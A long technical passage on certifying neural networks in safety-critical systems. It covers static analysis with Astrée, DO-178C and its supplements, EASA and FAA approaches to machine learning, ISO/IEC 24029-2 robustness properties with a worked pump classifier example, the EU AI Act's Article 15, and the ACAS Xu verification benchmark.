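Engineers must spend time investigating each false alarm in case it is real. If 1% of operations raise a false alarm, a program with 100,000 operations produces 1,000 of them. The École Normale Supérieure team gives 10% to 20% as the typical rate for general-purpose tools. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, states that even the few false alarms Astrée first produced had to be eliminated, for both safety and industrial reasons.

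Astrée's developers achieved this by building abstract domains for control software. For example, a program may set a flag when X is zero and later divide by X only if the flag is off. Astrée keeps the relation between X and the flag, so it raises no alarm. An analyser that tracks them separately has to warn of a division by zero because it loses this relation, just as intervals lose the relation between neurons that share an input.

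Digital filters, which smooth sensor signals, are harder to analyse. In one of the developers' examples, each new output includes 1.5 times the previous output minus 0.7 times the one before that. The real output stays bounded because these terms partly cancel. Interval arithmetic adds their sizes instead, so its bound eventually grows by almost 90% each cycle. Astrée has a special domain for filters and finds that the output stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

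Astrée also accounts for rounding. Near 10³⁸, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10³¹ apart, so adding or subtracting 10²¹ changes nothing. A program that computes (x + 10²¹) − (x − 10²¹) for such a number x gets 0, whereas exact arithmetic gives 2 × 10²¹. An analyser that assumed exact arithmetic could therefore prove something false about the real program.

The proof covers only run-time errors. To check that the software moves the rudder in the right direction, Airbus runs test scenarios against detailed requirements and simulates the aircraft's systems together.

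### How a proof counts under DO-178C

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same standard as ED-12C. Both the FAA and EASA accept it for airborne software. Under DO-178C, a manufacturer refines the system's requirements into increasingly detailed software requirements and then into code. It must trace each piece of code back to a requirement and verify each step by review, analysis or testing. The previous edition, DO-178B, which applied when Airbus first used Astrée, treated formal methods only as an alternative that the applicant had to justify separately.

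DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, explicitly allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. It covers abstract interpretation, theorem proving and model checking (a systematic search through a system's possible states). One DO-178C objective is that the source code is accurate and consistent, which includes freedom from overflow and from the use of uninitialised variables. A tool like Astrée can provide part of the evidence for this. The manufacturer still has to run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about source code relies on assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

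An applicant who relies on a formal analysis has to justify:

- **The method's soundness.** The notation also needs a precise mathematical meaning, so that everyone agrees on what the proof establishes.
- **The assumptions.** These include the ranges of the input data and the behaviour of the target computer. Astrée, for example, requires programs that don't request memory while running and contain no recursion (functions that call themselves).
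- **The tool.** A sound method can still have a faulty implementation, so the applicant may have to qualify the program that carries out the analysis.

DO-330, the standard for qualifying tools, has five levels, and the required level depends on how much harm a faulty tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, so for the most critical software it needs level 1, the strictest. An analyser can only miss an error that is already there, so it normally needs level 5. It needs level 4 if the manufacturer uses its results to justify dropping other verification work on highly critical software. A tool needs no qualification if someone checks its output.

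*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) applies the same principle to tools that use AI, which may not need qualification if their output is fully and independently verified. On that reasoning, a language model that writes rules for a network verifier might not need qualification if a trustworthy checker proves every rule sound.

The same justifications would apply to a proof about a neural network. The qualification of PyRAT would have to cover the configuration used, because the tool's protection against rounding errors doesn't work on graphics processors.

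### Why a trained network does not fit

The absence of run-time errors is a convenient property to prove because the definition of C largely determines what counts as an error, whatever the program does. Astrée could in principle analyse a neural network's C code, which is mostly loops that multiply and add, but a proof that these loops never overflow could also succeed for a network with random weights. No similar ready-made property exists for the network's task, so an engineer has to write one down. That is possible for a braking distance, but nobody has a formula for which combinations of pixels show a runway.

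In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain why several of DO-178C's methods fail for neural networks. Much of a network's intended behaviour is only implicit in its training data, so there is no complete list of requirements to refine step by step, and nobody can trace a single weight back to a requirement.

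Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed, also loses its value. In conventional software, an unexecuted branch can reveal a missing test or code that serves no requirement. In a neural network, every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

Engineers train a network on powerful computers with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, then convert the network to run on a small onboard processor. The conversion can introduce small differences, so evidence about the trained network may not apply to the version used in flight.

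In its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK CAA considers the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for systems based on machine learning. A special condition is an extra requirement that an authority sets for a particular project when the ordinary rules don't cover a new technology.

### EASA's AI levels and the W-shaped process

EASA has set out its approach in a series of concept papers, which describe the evidence it expects to require later. The current finished edition, Issue 02 of March 2024, applies to networks trained on labelled examples and, to a lesser extent, to models trained without labels. EASA classifies applications by how much authority the system has:

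- **Level 1, assistance to humans.** The system provides information (1A) or helps a person choose a decision or action (1B), and the person carries out every action.
- **Level 2, human-AI teaming.** The system can select and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B).
- **Level 3, advanced automation.** The system makes decisions and acts on them, either with a person supervising remotely (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). Issue 02 defines this level but gives no guidance for it.

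A separate scale, the item development assurance level (IDAL), reflects how serious a failure would be. It normally runs from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA initially accepts machine learning only at levels C and D, and models trained without labels only at level D. It cites limited operational experience and the lack of accepted methods for showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

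This restriction limits what a proof can add. The calculation that gives three billion failure-free hours for catastrophic failures gives about 300,000 for major ones, which a large fleet could fly. Testing is therefore most practical at the levels where EASA already accepts neural networks, while proofs would be most valuable at levels A and B, which are not yet open to them.

Learning assurance extends conventional development assurance to data and training. EASA defines it as the planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. The unit assessed is the "AI/ML constituent", which contains the model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A proof usually covers only part of this constituent because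 the verifier analyses the network alone, as in the satellite case.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and integration and testing up the other. EASA adds another V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, the applicant:

1. sets the constituent's requirements and defines its operational design domain (ODD);
2. collects, labels and checks the data, and divides them into training, validation and test sets;
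3. chooses a type of model, trains it and compares candidates on the validation set;
4. verifies the trained model on the test set and checks its stability and robustness;
5. converts the model for the onboard processor and turns it into software or hardware;
6. verifies the converted version, which EASA calls the inference model;
7. integrates it into the constituent and the larger system, and tests it with the real sensors or representative connections to them;
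8. confirms that the data and the verification work were adequate.

The model is verified twice, in steps 4 and 6, because the trained network differs from the one that flies. If the tests in step 4 reveal a weakness, the developers may go back and change the data or retrain the model. EASA warns that they may then need a new, independent test set.

### The objectives on stability and robustness

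EASA uses "stability" for a model's response to small fluctuations in its inputs, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for its behaviour in adverse conditions. Issue 02 has separate objectives for stability and robustness. Objectives for the learning process have numbers beginning with LM, and those for implementation have numbers beginning with IMP.

| Objective | What the applicant has to examine | Evidence EASA anticipates |
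|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Analysis of how changes in the data, wrong labels or random starting weights affect training |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model across the whole ODD | Test cases with disturbances such as sensor noise, for normal, edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Test cases such as snow and fog, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial cases; possibly formal methods |
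| IMP-06 | Whether conversion has damaged the model's properties | Specific verification methods, for example formal methods |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model across the whole ODD | The same kinds of test case as LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | Edge cases such as snow and fog, and inputs unlike the training data |

A local robustness proof most directly addresses LM-12 and IMP-09, because a small box around an input is a natural way to describe sensor noise. However, these objectives apply to the whole ODD, which local proofs can't cover for a network with many inputs.

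EASA covers formal methods under LM-13. It considers them a promising means of compliance, but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". That assessment is fair for image networks but too pessimistic for networks with only a few inputs. EASA has also studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace in a joint project, ForMuLA, and expected its MLEAP research project to refine the guidance on LM-13.

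EASA also suggests using formal tools to look for failures. An optimisation-based tool can search for an input that makes the network fail, and the developers can add that input to the training data and retrain. This may improve the network, but it doesn't prove anything about the new version. Retraining also changes the weights, so the developers have to redo any earlier proofs for the new network.

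Formal methods have a stronger position under IMP-06, where EASA expects specific verification methods to be necessary and names formal methods as an example. Suppose a verifier has proved that a classifier's margin, the difference between two of its outputs, is at least 0.3 throughout a box of inputs. The engineers then convert the network to 8-bit numbers, which shifts each output by at most 0.1. The margin can shrink by at most 0.2, so it is still at least 0.1 and the robustness proof still holds. If each output could shift by 0.2, the margin could shrink by 0.4, and the engineers would need a new proof for the converted network.

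The limit on the shift has to hold for every input in the box. Comparing the two networks on test data can't establish that, but a verifier can, by bounding the difference between their outputs. Verifying the properties directly on the converted network makes the comparison unnecessary, provided the verifier models the processor's arithmetic correctly. A related EASA objective, IMP-07, requires an analysis of the differences between the training and onboard platforms. EASA likewise waives it if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the onboard platform.

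Issue 02 leaves the choice of methods largely to the applicant, so a manufacturer that offers a robustness proof has to agree with EASA on what the proof is evidence for.

### What Issue 03 adds

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says it completes the technical scope of the agency's AI roadmap, with guidance for Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules or knowledge).

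*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, also describes changes to the underlying argument. EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system's behaviour, so it aims to limit and manage the uncertainty. The ODD serves as a "proxy" for traceability because developers can't trace an output to a requirement but can show that it occurred within the declared conditions. A proof over a region would suit this approach, because the applicant can relate the region directly to the ODD.

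For Level 3, the post describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over monitoring from a person. It also describes a possible one-step reduction in the required assurance level for AI systems that demonstrably make operations safer overall, which it calls a "net safety benefit". The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum. Issue 02 rules out any reduction for items inside an AI/ML constituent. A lower assurance level would normally mean less verification, so this change could reduce the demand for proofs for qualifying systems.

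### Which texts have legal force

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but EASA already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, so a manufacturer may have to meet their objectives before any general rule exists. EASA is preparing general rules under task RMT.0742, partly because the EU's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02.

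| Text | Latest known status, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DO-178C, DO-333, DO-330 | Published standards, in use for conventional software |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published in March 2024; not binding, but applied through special conditions |
| Concept Paper Issue 03 | Proposal; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed AI rules | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, with EASA's responses still outstanding in September |
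| Second notice of proposed amendment | Planned for 2026, but still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard | Draft; target publication date 31 December 2026 |

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment (NPA), a draft for public comment. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, writes that a second proposal will apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation, and EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it will link the framework to existing aviation regulations. Aircraft makers therefore don't yet have a general European rule on the requirements for a network in the cockpit.

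EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering body, are jointly writing the industry standard, which is meant to supply more of the practical detail. It will appear as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a W-shaped process like EASA's. One V covers requirements, data, training and verification of the model, and the other covers its implementation and integration. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart apply once the model becomes ordinary software or hardware.

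The draft that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe covers only levels C and D, because the working group hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but the current target is later. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists another working group meeting on 7 December 2026, and supporting documents, including one on use cases and another on reinforcement learning, for June 2027.

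The delay matters to EASA because it wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process, and wants more evaluation of the finished model.

### The FAA's application-by-application approach

The FAA set out its strategy in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024 after consultation with industry, but it has no equivalent of EASA's numbered objectives. Under the roadmap, the FAA starts from existing aviation rules and develops new methods only where those prove inadequate. American rules for aircraft equipment already require any system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, so the FAA can apply them to a neural network without first writing a law about AI.

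The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Initial approvals will concentrate on fixed models. Robustness proofs also require fixed models, because each proof holds only for a particular set of weights. The FAA wants developers to treat AI as a tool rather than a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who designed it.

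New applications go through an issue paper, in which the FAA and the applicant record how they will resolve a new certification question. Collins Aerospace used this process for a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is a surrogate model, meaning that it was trained to imitate the slower conventional algorithm it replaces. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, which let Collins and the FAA explore new kinds of evidence at low risk.

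Collins described the network's design, ODD, training data and training process, and provided test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out an acceptable method of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as evidence that existing processes can handle machine learning. This is encouraging, but the case is an easy one because engineers can check a surrogate against the original algorithm at any input. They have no such reference for a network that detects runways.

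EASA publishes objectives early so that manufacturers can see what it is likely to require, and it also has to write rules in response to the AI Act. The FAA expects to learn more from real projects. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker who contrasts "building from concrete examples" with trying to regulate every possibility in advance. The FAA acknowledges that its approach leaves uncertainty about acceptable methods, which makes it harder to bring products to market. Under EASA's approach, applicants may face objectives that nobody yet knows how to meet.

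In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics for which it expects requirements and specific evidence: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity and the completeness of its data. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a regression network, local robustness is a guaranteed limit on this change, and proving it on the onboard version would provide the kind of evidence about the finished model that the FAA wants. Expected error and confidence are statistical, so a robustness proof can't supply them.

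The FAA is also sponsoring research into a more general form of argument. Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly from GE's aerospace business, wrote a report for the agency on assuring machine learning through "Overarching Properties". Under this approach, an applicant argues that the stated intended behaviour is what the users need, that the system behaves as stated, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. A formal proof could support the second claim, but it could not show that the stated behaviour is what the users need.

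Manufacturers that sell in both the EU and the United States may have to satisfy both EASA and the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to certify. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which the EU and the United States recognise each other's findings. The authorities have since moved towards closer cooperation. In June, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported that their leaders would regularly review progress on certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

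## ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the European AI Act

In August 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 24029-2, the one international standard devoted to formal methods for neural network robustness. It is Part 2 of the series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* and, like other ISO/IEC standards, is voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which followed in 2024, makes robustness a legal duty for many AI systems but contains almost no technical detail about it. Manufacturers therefore rely on standards to learn what evidence will be enough.

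### From a domain to a criterion

Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, an engineer describes the network mathematically, writes the requirement as a formula and applies a formal method. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

Every requirement applies to a domain, a set of possible inputs that the engineer describes using clearly defined attributes. For a face-capture system, ISO/IEC suggests attributes such as a face at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of it visible. The domain serves much the same purpose as EASA's operational design domain (ODD), although an ODD also describes how often different conditions occur.

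ISO/IEC states its four properties only in words, so the formulas below are translations. An invented classifier shows how they work. It protects a pump motor at a waterworks and reads the motor's temperature T, from 0 to 100 °C, and its vibration V, from 0 to 10 mm/s. It computes the score

s = ReLU(T − 60) + 3 × ReLU(V − 4)

and chooses "slow" if s is 12 or more, and "full speed" otherwise. At 62 °C and 5 mm/s the score is 2 + 3 = 5, so the motor runs at full speed.

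### The four properties

Stability means that the output stays the same throughout a domain D. For a classifier f and an expected class c:

for all x in D: class of f(x) = c

Suppose the temperature reading can be off by up to 2 °C and the vibration reading by up to 1 mm/s. D is then the box from 60 to 64 °C and from 4 to 6 mm/s. The score is highest at the upper corner, where it is 4 + 6 = 10. That is below 12, so the classifier chooses "full speed" everywhere in the box, and the property holds.

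ISO/IEC 24029-2 also allows an open-ended version, in which the goal is to find the largest stable domain. If both errors are multiplied by k, the highest score is (2 + 2k) + 3(1 + k) = 5 + 5k, which is below 12 when k is less than 1.4. The motor's classification is therefore stable for errors under 2.8 °C and 1.4 mm/s.

A stability criterion must state the domain, the range of output values and the expected property. It also depends on knowing the right answer beforehand, since a stable answer can still be wrong. Chaotic systems do not behave regularly enough for stability to be relevant, so ISO/IEC advises against using it for them except to compare networks.

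Sensitivity measures how much the output varies, and the criterion sets a limit τ:

for all x and x′ in D: |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ τ

In the same box, the score ranges from 0 to 10. If the engineer set τ at 8, the classifier would fail the sensitivity criterion even though its decision never changes. ISO/IEC considers sensitivity best suited to regression, where the output is a quantity that engineers can often compare directly with a known true value.

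The published definition of sensitivity appears to contain an editing mistake. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, but a note adds that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft stated the opposite, which makes sense. The published text also defines model checking as "formal expression of a theory", words the draft used to define "model". A test report should therefore state its own formula instead of relying on the standard's glossary.

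Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. One way to measure the influence of input i is

Rᵢ(D) = the largest change in s when only input i varies within D.

The engineer then compares the ranking with an expected one. For a motor with worn bearings, they might expect vibration to matter more than temperature, so the criterion would be R_V(D) ≥ R_T(D). In the noise box, vibration can change the score by 6 and temperature by 4, so the classifier passes. Over the sensors' full ranges, vibration can change it by 18 and temperature by 40, so the classifier fails. Both calculations are correct, so a relevance result is of little use unless the domain is stated with it.

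ISO/IEC accepts that experts may disagree about relevance, since two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable. It recommends agreeing in advance how to settle such disputes, for instance by a vote. Even if a verifier proves the ranking, people still have to judge whether it makes sense.

Reachability covers a network that acts on its surroundings over many steps. It needs a model g of the environment, which gives the next state from the current state and the network's decision:

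xₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ, class of f(xₖ)); for all x₀ in X₀ and all k: xₖ is not in F

Here, X₀ is the set of starting states and F is the set of failures. Suppose the classifier runs once a minute, the motor warms by 3 °C a minute at full speed and cools by 2 °C a minute when slow, and failure means reaching 80 °C. The vibration term is never negative, so the classifier always outputs "slow" at 72 °C or above. A motor below 72 °C will be below 75 °C a minute later, and a motor between 72 and 75 °C will cool. Any motor that starts below 75 °C therefore stays below it, however long it runs and whatever the vibration sensor reads.

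This is the most useful of the four results for safety because it concerns the motor and not just the network's output, but it also needs the most assumptions. If a blocked pipe heated the motor by 10 °C a minute, the motor could go from 71 to 81 °C before the classifier reacted. When the environment behaves randomly, the criterion becomes a limit on the probability of reaching F.

### Networks, data and methods

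The standard covers four kinds of network:

- **Piecewise linear networks.** These include the ReLU networks in most current use, with convolutional and max-pooling layers. Engineers can verify them with solvers or with linear bounds such as CROWN's.
- **Binarised networks.** Their activations take only two values, so a Boolean formula can represent the network exactly and a logic solver can check it.
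- **Recurrent networks.** These process sequences and carry an internal state from one step to the next. Engineers can train a simpler automaton to imitate the network and check that, or use abstract interpretation for local robustness.
- **Transformers.** The self-attention layers, which combine information from all parts of the input, are the hardest to verify. One method breaks each layer into simpler operations and handles those separately.

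A proof about an imitation automaton is weaker evidence than a proof about the network, unless someone also proves how closely the two agree.

The standard's examples of input data include medical scans, camera images, audio, sensor readings over time and text. Images and signals usually have numerical attributes, such as brightness, but words in a sentence and links in a graph don't, so for those the engineer has to define what counts as a small change. ISO/IEC describes formal methods as "still applicable to all types of neural networks" despite their problems with scale. This is true in principle, but a method applied to a large network can return "unknown" every time.

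The methods fall into four families: solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. The *MLEAP final deliverable*, which a consortium wrote for EASA, uses the same families and notes that solvers can be complete or incomplete depending on the network, whereas abstract interpretation is incomplete but can handle large models. In reachability analysis, engineers repeatedly over-approximate the states the system can enter at the next step. If the environment is random, they add probabilistic model checking, which divides the states into cells and bounds the probability of reaching a failure.

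ISO/IEC also recommends formal methods at several stages of a network's life cycle. Developers can use them during design to identify the features the network recognises, and during verification to cover parts of the domain. Developers can also use them at deployment, when conversion to different hardware changes the arithmetic, and in operation, when the domain may shift.

### The rest of the 24029 series

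All parts of the series have the same main title, and Part 2 is the only one that concentrates on proof.

| Part | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | Technical report, published in 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods | International Standard, published in August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft; voting had closed by 28 April 2026 |
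| 5 | Applying the methodology to other AI algorithms | Proposal received in May 2024 |

In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", and notes that a system can be robust without being stable, and vice versa. Suppose the pump classifier gets 95 of 100 test readings right. Noise then makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct. Its accuracy is still 95%, so it is robust by this definition, but it is unstable because ten of its answers have changed. Conversely, if a change in the machinery makes the classifier's answers wrong and it keeps giving them, it is stable but not robust. A stability proof is therefore indirect evidence of robustness, though Part 1 calls stability a strong indicator of it.

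The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025), describes how to measure robustness by sampling. An engineer sets a threshold before the test, for example that the classifier may fail on at most 1% of disturbed readings. If 1,000 random readings from the noise box produce no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such readings is below about 0.3%. This guarantee is weaker than the proof above, but sampling also works for disturbances that nobody can describe with a formula, if the data contain them. The draft states that its statistical reliability methods are not sound, and presents statistical and formal methods as complementary.

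Part 3 also distinguishes in-domain robustness, which includes robustness to adversarial examples and rare events within the intended domain, from robustness to inputs outside that domain. Its example of an out-of-domain input is Austrian German given to a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany.

### One test report for ISO/IEC and EASA

The MLEAP report for EASA explains that ISO/IEC tends to use "robustness" for responses to both ordinary and adverse inputs, because performance has to hold in "any" condition. EASA calls the first stability and only the second robustness.

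If an aircraft maker used the pump classifier on a fuel pump, its tests would fall under different names:

| Test | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | EASA Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise of up to 2 °C and 1 mm/s | Stability, as one robustness property | Stability (LM-12, IMP-09) |
| Electrical interference that adds up to 3 mm/s to the vibration reading | Stability again, over a larger domain | Robustness (LM-13, IMP-10) |
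| Retraining from different random starting weights | Not among the four properties | Stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) |

The classifier passes the noise test but fails the interference test. At 62 °C, interference can raise a vibration reading of 5 mm/s to 8 mm/s, which gives a score of 14 and slows the pump unnecessarily. A report that gave only the noise result, under the heading "Robustness: proved", would be defensible in ISO/IEC's terms. However, an EASA reviewer could mistakenly take it as evidence for LM-13 and miss that nobody had reported on interference. The heading "Stability: proved" has a different problem, because EASA also uses "stability" for the training process, which the proof doesn't cover.

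The same calculations can serve both readers if the report states the disturbance and its size, the domain, the formula, the network version and the result for each one. It can then list the matching ISO/IEC property and EASA objective beside each calculation. ISO/IEC already requires much of this detail in a stability criterion.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act asks for

The AI Act places its main technical duties on providers of high-risk systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that before selling such a system, the provider must assess it against the Act's requirements and obtain the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Providers also have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after sale.

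Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If the system keeps learning in service, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence later training. The Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas ISO/IEC treats them as a matter of robustness.

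The article contains no metric, test method or pass mark. It applies to the whole system and allows the provider to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup. A thermostat that cuts the pump's power at 78 °C could therefore contribute to compliance without any change to the network.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the word "robustness" is too vague to test until the provider says what has to stay stable and against which disturbances. A formal criterion has to specify both, because its formula must name the output and the domain. The criterion doesn't establish whether 2 °C is the right amount of noise to consider. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that general standards would give providers enough detail for such choices. The Part 3 draft, which came out shortly after their paper, supports this doubt, because it requires thresholds but leaves their values to the organisation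 that runs the test.

### Harmonised standards

The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not extend to other requirements. Providers may use other methods, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

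An ISO/IEC standard does not give a presumption of conformity on its own. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for the AI standards, work through a joint committee, JTC 21, which collaborated with ISO/IEC on Part 2. They adopted Part 1 as a European document in 2023. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* also lists a project to adopt Part 2 unchanged, with a review that closed in January 2023. But in November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues reported that Part 1 was still the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted. Part 1 offers background and sets no requirements, so it provides little basis for a presumption of conformity.

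There is little evidence on how far the European drafts rely on the 24029 series. Numalis, a French company, states in a presentation that the draft trustworthiness framework sets the requirements for robustness and refers to the 24029 series for the assessment. Numalis takes part in the standards committees, so it is in a position to know, but it also helped write the series and sells a verifier based on abstract interpretation, so it has a commercial interest in that reading. JTC 21 has not always followed ISO/IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) that the committee had declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO/IEC.

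### Products and dates

An industrial AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The waterworks classifier could therefore qualify if it is meant to prevent danger, but probably not if it only reduces wear on the bearings.

The Act has two lists of existing EU product laws. Products covered by the first list, such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, fall under the Act directly if AI serves as a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. The second list covers aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment. Article 15 doesn't apply to these directly, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector, including the rules EASA is preparing for aircraft.

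Machinery was on the first list in 2024. The political agreement on the 2026 amendments moved it towards the sectoral route, under which AI requirements would come through the EU's Machinery Regulation. Makers of factory equipment should therefore check both amended texts.

The amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
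|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as water and energy supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products on the first list | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Whether a formal proof is compulsory

None of these texts requires a manufacturer to provide a formal proof. Article 15 does not specify a method, so a provider may offer a proof, test results or both. EASA's Issue 02 mentions formal methods as one possible kind of evidence.

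Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to requiring formal methods. A stability criterion has to establish that the property holds throughout a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples", which testing alone can rarely do. But the standard binds only manufacturers that choose to follow it or whose customers require it by contract. A harmonised standard that called for conformity with the whole series might not make formal methods mandatory, because the series also covers statistical and empirical methods. It would have to require Part 2 specifically or set a criterion that sampling can't meet.

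## ACAS Xu: verifying a drone collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version built from neural networks has become one of the most common test cases for verifiers. Researchers have proved many statements about these networks, but they have also found encounters in which an aircraft that follows the networks' advice collides with another. A proof about a network therefore doesn't necessarily establish that the system using it is safe.

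### From one table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu takes data about its own aircraft (the "ownship") and a nearby aircraft (the "intruder") and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° a second and a strong turn by 3°. The designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table.

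The table takes up more than 2 GB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), which is too much for many onboard computers. The latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. Together, these surrogate models need less than 3 MB.

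Two of the system's seven inputs select which network to run. They are the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (discretized into nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). There is one network for each of the 45 combinations. The selected network receives the other five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

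### Three of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and verifier developers still use them. Here are three of them, with angles converted from radians to degrees and speeds in feet per second:

| | Property 3 | Property 5 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 250 to 400 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder from straight ahead | Up to 3.4° either way | 11.5° to 22.9° to the left | 135° to 180° to the right |
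| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | 177.6° to 180° | −180° to −179.7° | −5.7° to 5.7° |
| Ownship speed | 980 to 1,200 | 100 to 400 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed | 960 to 1,200 | 0 to 400 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Networks | 42 of the 45 | One: previously clear of conflict, no vertical separation | One: previously weak left, 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation |
| Required result | Anything except clear of conflict | Strong right | Weak left or clear of conflict |

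Under Property 3, the system must not tell the ownship that it is clear of conflict when it and another aircraft are flying fast and almost head-on, about half a kilometre apart. The property does not apply to the three networks that handle cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and at least a minute remains before the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

In property 5, two slower aircraft are very close and flying in opposite directions, with the intruder ahead and slightly to the left. The ownship must turn hard right. In property 8, the intruder is behind and to the right, flying roughly the same way, and the ownship is already turning gently left. The ownship may continue or stop turning, but it must not tighten or reverse the turn.

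### Reluplex and the NP-completeness result

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It searches the region for an input that violates the property. If no such input exists, the property holds. Reluplex stores two values for each neuron, one before the ReLU and one after it. During the search, these values may temporarily be inconsistent with the ReLU function, and Reluplex corrects them as it goes.

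Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1. They ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1.

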